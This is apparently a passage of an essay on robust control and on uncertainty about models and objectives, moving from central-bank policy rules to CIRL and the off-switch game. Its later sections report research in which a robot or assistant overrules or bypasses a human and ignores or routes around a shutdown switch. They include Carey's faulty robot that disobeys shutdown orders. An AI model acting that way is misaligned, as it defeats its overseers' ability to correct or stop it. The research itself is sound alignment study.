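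Sims's other complaint is that the sets leave out some kinds of error. The papers he reviewed examined errors in the coefficients of small linear models but ignored the possibility that interest rates might reach zero and leave the central bank unable to stop a fall in prices. They also assumed an objective that treats output above its normal level as just as bad as output below it. The Federal Reserve did cut its rate almost to zero in December 2008, and kept it there for seven years. A detection test on American post-war data could not have revealed this risk, because those data contained no such episode. Giordani and Söderlind admit that a method with a single parameter is awkward for anyone worried about one specific error.

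### Caution or boldness

William Brainard's 1967 result became a standard argument for cautious central banks, and the first robust policy rules seemed to contradict it. The one-step problem shows how both can be right. An action u produces bu, the target is 1, and effort adds ru² to the loss, with r = 0.25. If b has mean m and variance s², the expected loss is

(m² + s² + r) u² − 2mu + 1,

and the best action is u = m / (m² + s² + r). The variance appears only in the denominator, so more doubt about b always means a weaker action. Economists call this *attenuation*. With b equal to 0.5 or 1.5 at equal odds, m is 1 and s² is 0.25.

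| Rule | u | Loss if b = 0.5 | Loss if b = 1.5 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (Brainard) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ignoring the doubt | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For any action below 1, the larger loss comes from b = 0.5, where the action is too weak to reach the target, so a stronger action reduces it. Compared with Brainard's rule, the worst-case rule reduces the largest possible loss by a tenth but raises the average loss by half, a poor trade-off for anyone who believes the odds are equal.

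How bold the worst-case action is depends on where the range for b ends. If b might be as high as 2.5, an action of 1 could overshoot badly, and the worst-case action drops to 0.67. Barlevy derives an extreme example in which there is no penalty for effort. If b lies between 0.01 and 1.99, the worst-case action is 1. If it lies between −0.01 and 2.01, any action might push the wrong way, and the best worst-case choice is to do nothing. The rule jumps from full action to none, although in the first case acting reduces the largest possible loss by only 2 per cent.

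Doubt can also make a policymaker who averages over the possibilities act more aggressively. Barlevy considers a policymaker who does not know how long shocks last. Suppose that a fraction of each shock, between 0.5 and 0.9, carries over to the next period, and that the policymaker must choose in advance what share of last period's shock to offset. Persistent shocks grow larger, so they do more damage when policy offsets too little of them. The worst-case rule offsets 0.77, more than the midpoint of 0.70. A policymaker who gives equal odds to 0.5 and 0.9 offsets even more, 0.82. So the early finding that robust central banks are aggressive came largely from the models that economists tried first.

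### Several models, all of them wrong

Hansen and Sargent's original planner has one approximating model and fears that it is wrong in some unspecified way, but a real central bank has several models and doubts all of them. The online chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Risk means not knowing the outcome but knowing the probabilities, ambiguity means not knowing how much weight each model deserves, and misspecification means not knowing how the models might be flawed.

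Hansen and Sargent proposed a way to combine the last two in 2022. They call the models that somebody built for a reason *structured*. Around these lie *unstructured* models, which nobody believes in particular and which serve only to represent the ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* after a first draft in 2019, supply axioms for this. The decision maker values a plan at the lowest value of

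average payoff under p + θ × (relative entropy of p from the nearest structured model),

where p ranges over all probability distributions. With one structured model, this is the earlier penalty problem. If θ is infinite, the decision maker considers only the structured models and takes the worst of them.

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (*Econometrica*), uses a closely related criterion. He calculates the cautious value for each structured model separately, then averages the results using the decision maker's probabilities for the models. To compare the two criteria, take a prospect worth 0 or 1, with θ = 1 and two equally probable models, one that puts the chance of 0 at 0.5 and another that puts it at 0.3.

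| Attitude | Value of the prospect |
|---|---|
| Trusts the models and averages them | 0.60 |
| Trusts the models and takes the worse one | 0.50 |
| Fears that both are wrong and averages (Lanzani) | 0.48 |
| Fears that both are wrong and takes the worse one (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues) | 0.38 |

More importantly, Lanzani lets the fear of misspecification depend on experience. After each observation, his decision maker divides the likelihood of the data under the best unstructured model by their likelihood under the best structured one. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of observations and by a constant c, becomes the new value of 1/θ. The fear therefore fades if a structured model explains the data well.

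One of Lanzani's examples shows what his rule prevents. A person can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out, and considers only two models of the coin, with a 90 or a 40 per cent chance of heads. The true chance is 60 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian comes to believe the 40 per cent model, the closer of the two in relative entropy, keeps betting on tails, and loses 0.2 per toss on average. Under Lanzani's rule, heads come up more often than that model predicts, which keeps 1/θ, the person's fear of model error, near 0.081/c. If c is below 0.2, this fear makes tails look worse than staying out, so the person stops betting. If the coin really did land heads 40 per cent of the time, the fear would fall to zero and the person would bet on tails and profit.

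Lanzani proves that, when one structured model fits best whatever the person does, a suitable c makes this rule nearly as good as playing safe if all the models are wrong, and nearly optimal if one is right. Rules that make the person's fear of model error always grow faster or slower with the evidence fail one of these tests in some problems. The rule can also produce cycles. A central bank whose conservative policy has predictable results grows confident and tries a more aggressive one, then retreats when the results surprise it. This partly meets Svensson's demand that the bank learn, but the right c differs from problem to problem, so choosing it still takes some of the judgement that went into choosing θ.

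Lanzani's ratio can be calculated because each model assigns a probability to the inflation rates or coin tosses that follow. Similarly, a model of a ship predicts how far the bow will swing, and the compass shows how far it did. Data can therefore count against a model, which gives an engineer or an economist grounds for saying how much error to guard against. The weight the owner gives to fuel use predicts nothing about the ship's motion, so no record of that motion can be evidence against it.

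## When doubt about the model and a change of objective give the same decisions

Data can be evidence against a model but not against an objective. Even so, someone who fears that the model is wrong can act exactly like someone who trusts the model but has a different objective, so an outsider who sees only their decisions will find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Three central banks that act alike

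With inflation one point above target, the central bank tightened by 1/2 when it trusted its model and by 2/3 when it doubted the model with θ = 2. It tightened more because the imagined opponent doubled the loss from any deviation the bank left uncorrected.

A second bank trusts the model completely but dislikes inflation twice as much. Apart from a constant for the noise, it minimises 2(1 − a)² + a², and it also tightens by two thirds. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, derive the general rule for problems with one variable. Under that rule, doubt here multiplies the weight on inflation by θ/(θ − c²), where c is the standard deviation of the shock. They warn that the equivalence may not hold with more variables.

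A third bank trusts the model and keeps the original weights, but is averse to risk. Instead of the average loss, it minimises

(1/α) ln E[ exp(αL) ],

where L is the loss and α measures the aversion. The exponential makes large losses count for more. At α = 0.5, a fair coin toss between losses of 0 and 2 is as bad as a certain loss of 1.24, not 1. With a normal shock, this criterion raises the weight on inflation to 1/(1 − αc²), which is the doubting bank's weight if α = 1/θ. So at α = 0.5 the third bank tightens by two thirds as well.

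Engineers call this *risk-sensitive control*. David Jacobson introduced the exponential criterion in 1973 and related it to a game against an opponent. From 1981, Peter Whittle extended it to controllers with imperfect measurements. If αc² reaches 1, the average is infinite whatever the bank does. Whittle called this point "neurotic breakdown". The doubting bank's problem breaks down at the same point, when θ falls to c².

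### The same equations in H-infinity control

Keith Glover and John Doyle announced the simple formulas for H-infinity controllers in 1988, and their paper also set out the relation to risk sensitivity. The one-state plant from the H-infinity game, whose deviations grow at a rate of 1, illustrates this relation. At γ² = 2, the designer who faces an opponent uses a gain of 4.45 instead of the ordinary 2.41. A designer who trusts the plant, expects random noise of intensity 1, and minimises the long-run average of exp(αL), where L is the total cost, also chooses 4.45 when α = 1/(2γ²), or a quarter. For the ordinary gain, this criterion is infinite over a long enough run. A designer who considered neither an opponent nor risk, but weighted x² about 10.9 times as heavily, would choose 4.45 too. Someone who knows only the gain therefore cannot tell which of the three designed the controller.

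Backus and colleagues found that the match between doubt and risk aversion does not depend on linear models and quadratic losses, although they had at first suspected that it did. The match follows from the entropy formula, −θ ln E[exp(−V/θ)]. The doubter gets this value by finding the worst model, given the penalty. A person who trusts the model and has exponential risk aversion calculates it directly. Both therefore give every plan the same value and rank all plans alike.

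In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model of preferences that separates dislike of risk from dislike of uneven spending over time. Hansen and Sargent remark that Epstein and Zin used the same operator, the rule that turns an uncertain future into one number, "with no connection to robustness".

Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini showed in 1999 that a household that doubts its income model spends and saves like one that trusts the model and discounts the future less. But the two households would pay different prices for risky assets.

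### Risk aversion of 50, or doubt about growth

Asset prices therefore looked like the better evidence. In the post-war American data used by QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, shares returned 2.27 per cent a quarter on average and a safe asset 0.32 per cent. The difference has a standard deviation of 7.67 per cent, so the reward per unit of risk was about 0.25. In the standard theory, no asset can offer a reward per unit of risk much above γ times the standard deviation of consumption growth, where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion (not the H-infinity bound). That standard deviation is only 0.5 per cent a quarter, so matching the data requires a γ of about 50.

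Someone with a risk aversion (γ) of 50 would give up 8.7 per cent of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that adds or removes 10 per cent. At a γ of 1, a common assumption, they would give up 0.5 per cent. The standard theory also ties risk aversion to a dislike of uneven spending over time, so in a growing economy a γ of 50 would imply a safe interest rate of about 25 per cent a quarter.

Tallarini (2000), in *Risk-sensitive real business cycles*, used Epstein-Zin preferences to raise risk aversion while holding fixed the attitude to uneven spending over time. With risk aversion of γ = 50, the predicted safe rate is about 0.9 per cent a quarter, still too high but no longer absurd. Higher risk aversion greatly improved the model's predictions about asset prices and barely changed the movements of aggregate quantities such as output. Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found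 risk aversion of 50 or 100 in portfolios, insurance deductibles, pay for risky jobs or lottery sales.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, kept Tallarini's formula and changed its interpretation. Their consumer has a γ of 1 and doubts the model of consumption growth. They used detection error probabilities to decide how much doubt is reasonable, and compared two models of consumption, one in which every shock is permanent and one in which consumption returns to a fixed trend, closing 2 per cent of the gap each quarter.

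| Chance of picking the wrong model, 235 quarters | Feared shift in each shock, in standard deviations | γ with the same effect, permanent shocks | γ with the same effect, fixed trend | Reward per unit of risk (data: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no doubt) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 23 | 110 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 34 | 168 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 44 | 215 | 0.22 |
| 3% | 0.25 | 50 | 245 | 0.25 |

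Under the risk reading, the same investor needs a γ of 50 for one model and 245 for the other. (QuantEcon's text gives 75 for the second, but its formulas imply 245.) Under the doubt reading, both models match the reward at the same error probability, 3 per cent. This is the best argument for the doubt reading, since a person's taste for risk should not depend on which model an economist writes down.

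But 3 per cent is well below the usual 10 to 20 per cent, and doubt of the usual size accounts for only 45 to 68 per cent of the reward. QuantEcon says that for probabilities of 5 to 20 per cent, the feared growth rate lies inside or very near a band of two standard errors around the estimated one. That is generous, since the feared rate is 1.7 standard errors below the estimate at 20 per cent, 2.6 at 10 per cent and 3.3 at 5 per cent. At 3 per cent it is 3.8 below, and most statisticians would rule it out. So doubt explains much, but probably not all, of the reward.

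Even moderate doubt has large effects because small errors in growth add up. At 10 per cent, the consumer fears growth of 0.41 per cent a quarter instead of 0.495. After 60 years of permanent shocks, that difference would leave consumption 18 per cent lower.

### What business cycles cost

Whether we read the decisions as reflecting doubt about the model or a different objective changes an estimate that matters for policy. Lucas asked how much consumption people would give up to eliminate economic fluctuations. Barlevy (2005) gives Lucas's approximation as half of γ times the variance of consumption around its trend, and his first answer as 0.008 per cent. Lucas later estimated about 0.05 per cent. Either figure suggests that further smoothing the economy would benefit people very little.

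With permanent shocks and Tallarini's preferences, the cost is about 0.25 per cent of consumption multiplied by γ. At a γ of 34, which corresponds to a detection error of 10 per cent, QuantEcon's exact figure is 8.9 per cent. If γ measures risk aversion, people would give up that much consumption for a smooth path, so stabilising the economy is very valuable. If γ measures doubt, smoothing is worth only 0.25 per cent, and the rest is what the consumer would give up to remove the doubt while consumption kept fluctuating. For a consumer with a fixed entropy budget, the part due to doubt is twice as large, because no penalty is added back. Barillas and colleagues conclude that asset prices contain information about the benefits of removing model uncertainty, not about the fluctuations that Lucas studied.

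Not all economists have accepted this. In *Welfare Implications of Asset Pricing Facts*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Lopez reads nearly 30 years of market data as evidence that fluctuations are costly, and concludes that removing consumption volatility should take priority over inflation targeting. If asset prices mostly reflect doubt about long-run growth, they are much weaker evidence for that ranking.

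### Choices that would separate them

QuantEcon concludes that asset prices alone cannot distinguish doubt about the model from a change of objective. The example of the three central banks shows which other choices can. The table assumes that the bank that doubts its model keeps its detection error probability fixed as data accumulate and has no doubts about the coin.

| Situation | Doubts the model (θ = 2) | Averse to risk (α = 0.5) | Double weight on inflation |
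|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem: tightening | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Shocks half as large: tightening | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Four times as much data: tightening | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Certain loss as bad as a fair coin toss between 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.24 | 1 |

An adviser who inferred from the doubting bank's record that it cared twice as much about inflation would predict its next decision correctly as long as nothing changed. Once shocks became smaller, the adviser would recommend too much tightening because they had misjudged what the bank wants.

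The last row is a simple example of Lucas's objection. People can roughly know the odds of bets such as an insurance deductible or a lottery ticket, and on these bets someone who doubts the model behaves like anyone else with the same ordinary risk aversion. In 2011 the economist Tomasz Strzalecki gave axioms for Hansen and Sargent's penalty criterion and showed how comparing bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds can separate risk aversion from doubt about the model.

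If estimates implied more risk aversion in Argentina than in the United States, Backus and colleagues would find it more plausible to attribute the difference to doubt about the model than to national character. They also note that the two readings can lead to very different predictions when a new policy changes how uncertain people are about the model.

### Performance requirements written as model errors

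Engineers have also done the reverse, by writing what the owner wants as if it were an error in the model. Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein did this in 1982 with what Safonov and Fan call "fictitious uncertainties".

Suppose a ship's owner wants to cut the effect of slow disturbances on the heading by at least four fifths. In the notation of H-infinity control, S is the factor by which the control loop multiplies each disturbance, and the designer sets V to 5 at low frequencies and requires |VS| to be below 1. Now suppose the ship also carries a device that multiplies the heading error by up to 5, with any shift in phase, and adds the result to the disturbances. Each trip around the loop then multiplies the signal by up to 5|S|, so the signal is certain to die out only if 5|S| is below 1. The ship therefore stays stable with every such device aboard exactly when it meets the owner's requirement.

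The real error in the rudder model can then go into the same calculation. With both errors present, the loop is on the edge of instability when

1 + WTΔ − VSΔₚ = 0,

where Δ is the real error and Δₚ the imaginary device, each of size at most 1. The two terms can cancel the 1 only if |WT| + |VS| reaches 1. Requiring stability against both errors therefore gives |VS| + |WT| < 1, the condition for good performance on every plant in the set. One test of stability, using the structured singular value μ, now covers the owner's wishes and the designer's ignorance.

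With S = 0.1, T = 0.9, W = 0.3 and V = 5, the sum VS + WT is 0.77, which is below 1, so the design passes. If the owner asks for V = 8, the sum is 1.07 and the design fails. If V stays at 5 but the rudder model is twice as inaccurate (W = 0.6), the sum is 1.04 and the design also fails. A more demanding owner and a worse model have the same kind of effect because both raise the same sum.

This works only for requirements that limit amplification at each frequency. It does not work for an owner who cares about the average heading error in ordinary seas, which LQG control minimises. Doyle admitted this compromise on performance in 1996.

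The compromise was partly avoidable. In a Caltech thesis the same year, Fernando Paganini described noise as the set of signals that pass statistical tests for having no pattern, and took the worst case over that set. The opponent could no longer put all its energy into one frequency, so designers could check the older, average measure of performance across a whole set of plants. Doyle thought this essentially completed the research that LQG's lack of robustness had started, though some questions about designing controllers remained.

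### A worst case over objectives

The owner's weight V appears in a list of errors, but the calculation takes it as known. The imaginary device may take any allowed form, while the 5 stays fixed. Likewise, the bank with the doubled weight on inflation knows it wants that weight. Both translations turn one known objective into another, so neither can be used to work out which objective is right for a bank or a shipowner.

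Someone might still try to treat the weights as robust control treats the model, by listing the possible ones and preparing for the worst. Suppose the bank does not know whether a point of inflation matters as much as a point of tightening or twice as much. It can write the two candidates as

(1 − a)² + a² and 2(1 − a)² + a².

Suppose a bank that tightens by a is unsure whether its loss is (1 − a)² + a² or 2(1 − a)² + a². The second loss is never smaller than the first, so it is the worst case, and the bank tightens by two thirds. Halving the second loss, to (1 − a)² + ½a², leaves its ranking of every action, and of every gamble over actions, unchanged. But the first loss is now never smaller than the second, so it becomes the worst case, and the bank tightens by one half.

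The answer has changed although the bank's uncertainty has not. This problem doesn't arise with models because their probabilities must add up to 1, which puts them on one scale, and relative entropy can then measure how far apart they are. Objectives have no common scale, so a worst case over them depends on the units in which each one is written.

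## Why doubt about the objective disappears in an average

A bank or shipowner unsure of the objective could average over the candidates instead of preparing for the worst one. But under fairly ordinary conditions, the doubt then has no effect on the decision.

In the one-step problem the loss is (bu − 1)² + ru². Suppose b is certainly 1, while the weight on effort, r, is 0 or 0.5 with equal odds. The average loss is (u − 1)² + 0.25u², the same as if r were certainly 0.25, so the best action is still 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if r were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.3. The loss from this action is 0.04 if r is 0 and 0.36 if r is 0.5, but no other action does better on average. Doubt about b, by contrast, lowered Brainard's best action to 0.67.

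### Only the mean reward matters

The same holds in any Markov decision process. A policy determines how many times, on average, the decision maker will take each action in each state. Write d(s,a) for that number, discounted if later rewards count for less. The policy's expected return is

Σ d(s,a) R(s,a),

where R(s,a) is the reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. The counts d depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward. If the true reward function is R₁ with probability p₁ and R₂ with probability p₂, the expected return is

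p₁ Σ d R₁ + p₂ Σ d R₂ = Σ d (p₁R₁ + p₂R₂).

The bracket on the right is the average reward function. Every policy gets the same score as it would if that average were known to be the true reward, so the best policy is also the same. LQG control is a special case, since its cost is linear in the weights Q and R, and a designer who is unsure of them needs only their averages.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls the result that doubt about the objective disappears in an average well known. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by the same four Berkeley researchers, builds on a version from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses an expert's observed behaviour to infer a probability for each reward function the expert might have.

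The proof multiplies R₁ and R₂ by the same d. It therefore assumes that the decision maker follows the same policy whichever reward function is true, so nothing they observe along the way may depend on the reward function. The assumption holds for an AI system that optimises a frozen reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score the system's outputs.

For doubt about the objective to disappear, the decision maker must also care about the average. A worst-case planner in the one-step example would choose 0.67, the best action for r = 0.5.

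### The average depends on the units

Averaging over objectives has the same problem with units as taking the worst case over them. Multiplying the second candidate, (u − 1)² + 0.5u², by ten leaves its own best action at 0.67, but the sum of the two candidates becomes 11(u − 1)² + 5u², and the best compromise moves from 0.80 to 11/16, or 0.69. This has the same effect as making the second candidate ten times as probable as the first.

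Boutilier (2003) studied this problem for software that decides on a user's behalf with only a rough estimate of the user's utility function. He found that decisions based on the average are "sensitive to the precise representation of the utility function", and looked for conditions under which such decisions make sense.

Someone has to decide how a unit of loss under one candidate compares with a unit under the other. In the original form of the example, doing nothing gives a loss of 1 under both candidates, and hitting the target without effort gives a loss of 0 under both. That scale treats the target as equally important in each case, though an owner could reasonably decide otherwise.

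### Why transition probabilities need more than their mean

Rewards add up over time, whereas transition probabilities multiply. Suppose a machine's yearly chance of survival is either 0.5 or 1, and its owner thinks the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.25 or 1, which averages 0.625. Squaring the average yearly chance, 0.75, gives only 0.5625. If the machine earns 10 at the end of the second year and the owner can sell it for 6 today, the owner should keep it, but would wrongly sell it if they used the average yearly chance. Over ten years the true average is 0.50, while raising 0.75 to the tenth power gives 0.06.

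The two figures differ because the same unknown chance applies every year. If the chance were drawn afresh each year, 0.75 would be the right figure. An unknown reward can stay the same every year without causing this problem, but it must be independent of the transitions. If the machine earned 10 when its yearly chance was 1 and nothing when it was 0.5, keeping it would be worth 5, while multiplying the average earnings by the average chance of survival would give 3.1.

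*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), Silver's doctoral work at MIT under the operations researcher Ronald Howard, treats doubt about transitions and doubt about rewards one after the other. For uncertain transitions, Silver put a probability distribution over each row of the transition table and updated it by Bayes' rule after each observed move. To value a process, he needed the average long-run share of time it would spend in each state. Even with two states and one uncertain probability, the answer required a special function from physics, and for three or more states he resorted to simulation.

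Silver then assumed that the transitions were known and the rewards uncertain, and remarked that this was "easier to handle in most respects". The expected reward per period is

Σ πᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ E(rᵢⱼ),

where πᵢ is the long-run share of time in state i, pᵢⱼ the chance of moving from i to j, and E(rᵢⱼ) the average reward for that move. Only the means of the rewards appear. Silver spent almost 130 pages on uncertain transitions and 30 on uncertain rewards, and left the case where both are uncertain to later research.

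He also found in simulations that mean transition probabilities often approximate the long-run shares well. In one example, a mouse moves between two cages, and it could be either of two mice with different habits. The expected share of time in the first cage is 0.439, and the average of the two mice's transition tables gives 0.438. The approximation fails badly for the machine because it can leave the working state for good.

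### Information still to come

Silver's last chapters on rewards show how the spread becomes important again. A vendor named Joe can run a concession stand at five Boston Bruins hockey games, at a cost of $161 a game. His revenue depends on the results of that game and the one before. His expected revenue is $156.40 a game, so he should decline, however uncertain that figure is.

A friend who once ran a similar stand can tell Joe the takings of a single game that followed a tie. If the Bruins tied that game too and the friend took more than $205, Joe's estimate rises enough for him to accept. The thresholds are $361 after a win and $393 after a loss. The news has only about a 15 per cent chance of changing his mind, but Silver calculates that Joe should pay up to $9.25 for it. The news would have been worthless if Joe had been certain of his average revenues.

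The one-step problem has the same structure. A decision maker who learns r before acting chooses u = 1 if r is 0, with no loss, and u = 0.67 if r is 0.5, with a loss of 0.333. Learning r lowers the expected loss from 0.200 to 0.167, so the information is worth 0.033.

Silver's rewards were sums of money, which have a common unit and which a friend can look up in his accounts. The weight a shipowner puts on fuel has no common unit and cannot be looked up, so information about it has to come from the owner.

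Information due tomorrow changes today's choice only if today's choice limits what one can do tomorrow. Suppose an act is worth +3 or −2 with equal odds, and the decision maker will learn which by tomorrow. Acting today is worth 0.5 if the act is irreversible. Waiting is worth 1.5, since the decision maker will then act only in the good case. If they could undo the act tomorrow without loss, acting today would also be worth 1.5. If undoing it meant a loss of 1, acting today would be worth 1, and waiting would be better.

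### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses among sets of options today and will pick one option from the chosen set later. Someone who knows their future tastes values a set only for its best option. Kreps showed that someone who strictly prefers a set to each of its parts behaves as if "uncertain about future tastes".

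A diner is booking a table for tomorrow, when she is equally likely to want steak or fish. A meal is worth 3 to her if it is what she wants and 1 if it is not. A restaurant that serves only one of the two dishes is therefore worth 2 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 3. If she had to order today, her doubt would make no difference, as the mean-reward result implies.

Her bookings do not reveal how probable each taste is. Suppose instead that she has a one-in-four chance of wanting steak, in which case she values steak at 6 and fish at 2, and that otherwise she values fish at 2 and steak at 2/3. The three restaurants are again worth 2, 2 and 3. Only the product of each taste's probability and the size of its values matters, just as multiplying a candidate objective by ten had the same effect as making it ten times as probable. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for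 Flexibility*, criticises the earlier models because they could not separate tastes from beliefs about tastes.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* gives the person a richer set of options, and her choices among them identify which tastes she thinks possible. Ahn and Sarver added data on what people later choose. If the diner orders steak a quarter of the time, and she foresaw her own tastes correctly, the probability she gave to wanting steak was one quarter, and the scale of her utility under each taste can be calculated. The scale problem can therefore be solved for a person whose later choices can be observed many times.

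### A robot that learns what a person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a person's behaviour as the source of information about the objective. A human and a robot act in the same Markov decision process and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with probabilities over the possible reward functions and revises them as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and these probabilities.

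In their example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Without further information about θ, the robot uses the mean, θ = 0.5, and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

Suppose the human makes two of whichever item she prefers. If she makes staples, the robot learns that θ is below 0.5. It will learn nothing more, so it acts on the new mean of θ, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Likewise, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes paperclips. Its output is now worth 67.5 on average.

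The human can do better still by teaching. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1. But the robot responds to two staples by making 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Under the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot would misread her demonstration if it assumed she was just making two items as efficiently as possible.

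A single action may not reveal the human's goal. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she values only staples or that she values both items equally. A human who values both equally might choose any of her three options, so if she makes two staples, the robot can be only 75 per cent sure that she wants staples alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's certainty is limited in this way whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another, even if the human never errs.

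Calculating the best plan takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that the two players can agree on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

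### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the act and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human can either allow the act or switch the robot off. Suppose the act is again worth +3 or −2 to the human at equal odds, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 1.5 on average, because she allows the act when it is worth +3 and switches the robot off when it is worth −2.

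A robot certain that the act was worth 0.5 would have the same mean but would gain nothing by waiting. Waiting also wouldn't help if the switch went off at random, since the robot would average 0.5 when left running and get 0 when switched off. The uncertain robot gains 1 by waiting because the human's decision depends on what the act is worth.

Human error weakens the case for waiting. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 1.5 − 2.5e, so it is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident that the act is worth +3.

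| Robot's confidence in +3 | Value of acting | Value of waiting, human always right | Largest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.70 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

A robot that has learned a great deal about what the human wants will overrule her unless she almost never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

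They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the worth of the act is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow the act as its worth rises. The spread σ² now multiplies the entire benefit, though it had no effect on a robot that would learn nothing more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human sends the robot a message about her preference, similarly finds that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

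A designer might respond by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The robot then defers more, but its work is worth less to the human, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another way to learn the human's preferences might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

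Units also matter here if the human is fallible. If the bad outcome is multiplied by ten, from −2 to −20, waiting is still worth 1.5 with a human who is always right, so the robot still waits. But acting on its own is now worth −8.5, so if the human errs more than 13 per cent of the time, the robot switches itself off instead of acting.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files on the user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely.

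| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing from the question. A user on version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user on version 2.0 should agree. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user can infer from the question that the code is modern. Refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0 is then right every time, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, even though both want the same thing.

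If the assistant could tell the user the code's type, the user could make every decision and the payoff would rise to 2. Partial improvements are less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less when the user is better informed or when the two can exchange a limited message.

### When the true objective is not on the list

A robot that is unsure which of several objectives is right can still be certain that one of them is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which that certainty is mistaken. A robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, and the robot believes the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both figures are above 1, so it takes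 the risky act whatever the human says.

The error and θ = 1 coincide 5 per cent of the time, so the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5, while the other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9. An off switch does not help, because as far as the faulty robot can tell, a human who wants it to stop has made a mistake, so it has no reason to obey.

Carey then supposes that engineers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can ask for the safe act and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This works until the faulty robot finds a route that avoids the point where the switch operates. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot switch itself off even when it is not faulty. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received keeps it from avoiding the switch only if avoiding the switch would reduce its reward.

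Hansen and Sargent's planner fears that the truth lies outside any model that somebody has written down. Carey's robot assumes that the true reward function is among those it considers, and for this reason Carey calls the theorems about the off-switch game "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He argues that to make the theorems apply, designers would have to build a robot that is uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with all possible worlds and values.

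## How engineers and economists settled the objective

Carey's faulty robot went wrong because its designers had drawn up a list of possible objectives that left out the true one. Control engineers and economists rarely drew up such lists. Engineers dealt with doubts about the objective outside the mathematics, by looking at how a design behaved and changing the weights if they disliked the result. Economists mostly agreed, as a rule of method, to treat people's tastes as fixed.

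### Weights found by trial

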